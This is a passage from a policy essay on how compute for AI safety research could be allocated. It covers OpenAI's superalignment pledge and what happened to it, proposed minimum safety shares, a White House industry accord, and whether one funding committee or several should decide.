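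This arrangement would give the committee real power while using little compute, since many such studies need only a few thousand questions. It would also let the lab see how researchers used their access. Spillover would remain a problem, perhaps a larger one than usual, because the lab would be the first to learn anything useful about its own model.

The main objection is that the lab could end the arrangement whenever it liked. A researcher whose career depends on access to Claude's internals has a reason not to publish something that embarrasses Anthropic, even if nobody there threatens her. A contract for several years, with a right to publish and a committee whose members the lab can't dismiss, would reduce this pressure. A law could go further and require access. Labs would reasonably object that every additional person who can reach a model's internals makes theft more likely, although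 the risk is smaller if outsiders receive only results.

### Rules for the labs' own compute

Since the labs have most of the compute, a rule about how they divide it could matter more than any new pool. A lab can adopt such a rule, or a government can impose one.

#### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the best-known voluntary rule. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The superalignment team would lead the work, and other teams would contribute.

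The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered only compute that OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023. A fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year is about 20,600 H100 equivalents, which would be only 1.2% of what OpenAI used by the end of 2025. The share could have been somewhat higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

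It was also unclear how to count the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Fortune's investigation into the superalignment team, cites a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. At 5% a year, the promise would have come to about 0.3% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025.

The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. It could ask for more between reviews, but Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused. They also said the team lost its only effective advocate when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, stopped taking part after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. One source thought the shortage had begun earlier. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing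 it.

That summer five US senators asked Altman, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what share of OpenAI's compute was going to safety research if the company didn't intend to provide the 20%. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise, which it now described as 20% of its computing resources for "safety-related research" over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). That category is much wider than the alignment of superintelligence, and a company could count a lot of routine product testing towards it.

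Tech Brew reports that a 2026 New Yorker investigation found the superalignment team had received only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Any future rule that sets a target in chip-hours would have to weight the hours by performance, because a lab could otherwise meet the target by giving its safety teams the slowest chips.

The people who refused the team's requests also had to find compute for OpenAI's products, and clearer wording in the pledge wouldn't have changed that. Supporters of voluntary pledges can say that this one was badly written and that a better one might work. A better pledge could name a team, a unit and a yearly amount, and let an outside auditor publish the result.

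#### A third of research budgets

Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because the target is a share of budgets, it covers salaries as well as chips.

A lab that spends heavily on chips couldn't bring safety to a third of its research spending by hiring alone. Suppose compute makes up 80% of that spending and staff the other 20%. If half the staff budget went to safety, that would cover 10% of the total, and the lab would still need to give safety about 29% of its research compute. Anthropic reported 6% for its sample week in July.

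A budget target lets a lab spend on either people or chips, which makes sense if safety research is short of people. But "ethical use" is vague, and a lab could count many ordinary expenses as ethical use.

#### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more detailed proposal for US law in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote it in about a week and calls its ideas tentative. In the main example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

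They think a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would by default have to publish the results and code from any work done with its safety compute. If it secretly used this compute to build a better model, it would pay the whole cost and then have to share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with access to the company's records would check that it had published what it should, and could allow it to withhold some details.

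The AI Futures Project admits that requiring publication might lead companies to use older and less relevant systems for the research, because they won't want to test their most advanced ones if they have to reveal how they work. It would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went into capability research, and raise the share as the rules improved.

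They assume that 25% of a lab's compute in safety research would produce as much capability progress as another 5% in capability research. That makes k equal to 0.2, the value Gan also chose, and neither choice is based on data. Moving from Gan's starting case to the proposed shares would cut effective capability compute from 51% of the lab's total to 10%. With Gan's square-root relationship, capability research would then run at about 44% of its former pace. Unlike a public pool, such a rule could therefore both add safety research and slow the development of more capable systems.

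It also matters whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, which source hurts customers less depends on how much compute they would get once the capability research was finished. For a lab that devotes as little compute to paying customers as Anthropic does, Gan finds that taking it from capability research hurts them less. This result depends on the model's other assumptions, but it suggests that a rule setting only a safety share would leave the lab with an important choice about where to take the compute from.

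Fixed shares have the advantage of treating all companies alike. The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside experts, but warns that a hostile government could use such estimates to punish a company it dislikes. But fixed shares would slow research most while models are still relatively weak, when the forecasters think extra time is worth less. The Institute for Progress partly avoids this problem by asking companies to move resources only after their automated research passes a risk threshold.

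A minimum share would do little by itself for researchers outside the labs. The company would still choose the topics, and would probably prefer safety problems that also trouble its customers. The AI Futures Project allows companies to meet the requirement by donating compute to safety non-profits. Five percent of the five largest labs' compute in December 2025 was about 305,000 H100 equivalents, at least 80 times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot. Even a tenth of that would greatly expand what outsiders could do, if they could find enough people to use it. But a lab that picked the recipients could reward friendly ones, so the compute would support independent work only if an independent committee divided it.

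#### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four parts: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. None specifies how much compute should go to safety research. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

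The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both comply while measuring different things. Still, auditors already inside the labs could later check compute shares too, if the companies kept suitable records. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows that its measures might eventually become law.

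Controls are easier for a company to accept than a minimum share because they don't limit its spending on better models. There is also a reasonable argument for putting controls first, since they can prevent an accident this year, while a larger research budget may take several years to produce anything useful. But a lab could satisfy all four parts of the accord and still end its alignment research.

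### One committee or several

All three arrangements give a person or committee more power over what alignment researchers do, and whoever holds that power may choose badly. An astronomer who is refused time on Webb can apply again next year to observe the same galaxy. If a committee controlled most of the compute for alignment and turned down the approach that would have worked, researchers might not discover the mistake before they needed that approach.

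Suppose an unusual idea appeals to one funder in five. With a single committee, it has a 20% chance of support. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real funders often consult the same experts, so the difference would be smaller. The Alignment Project lists 16 funders, but they share a shortlist and separately score only the ideas that pass the first screening.

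The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. A pointless study of flattery would only waste some compute, but capability research that most funders consider dangerous could also go ahead with a single willing funder. People therefore have good reason to want one gatekeeper when they are trying to slow capability research, and several when they are choosing among alignment topics.

Having several funders also causes duplication and extra paperwork, and each may be too small to pay for a large experiment. A shared fund could keep some of the variety by letting each member support one project a year that the panel had rejected. A lab that offered access to its models could let two committees with different members each award half of that access.
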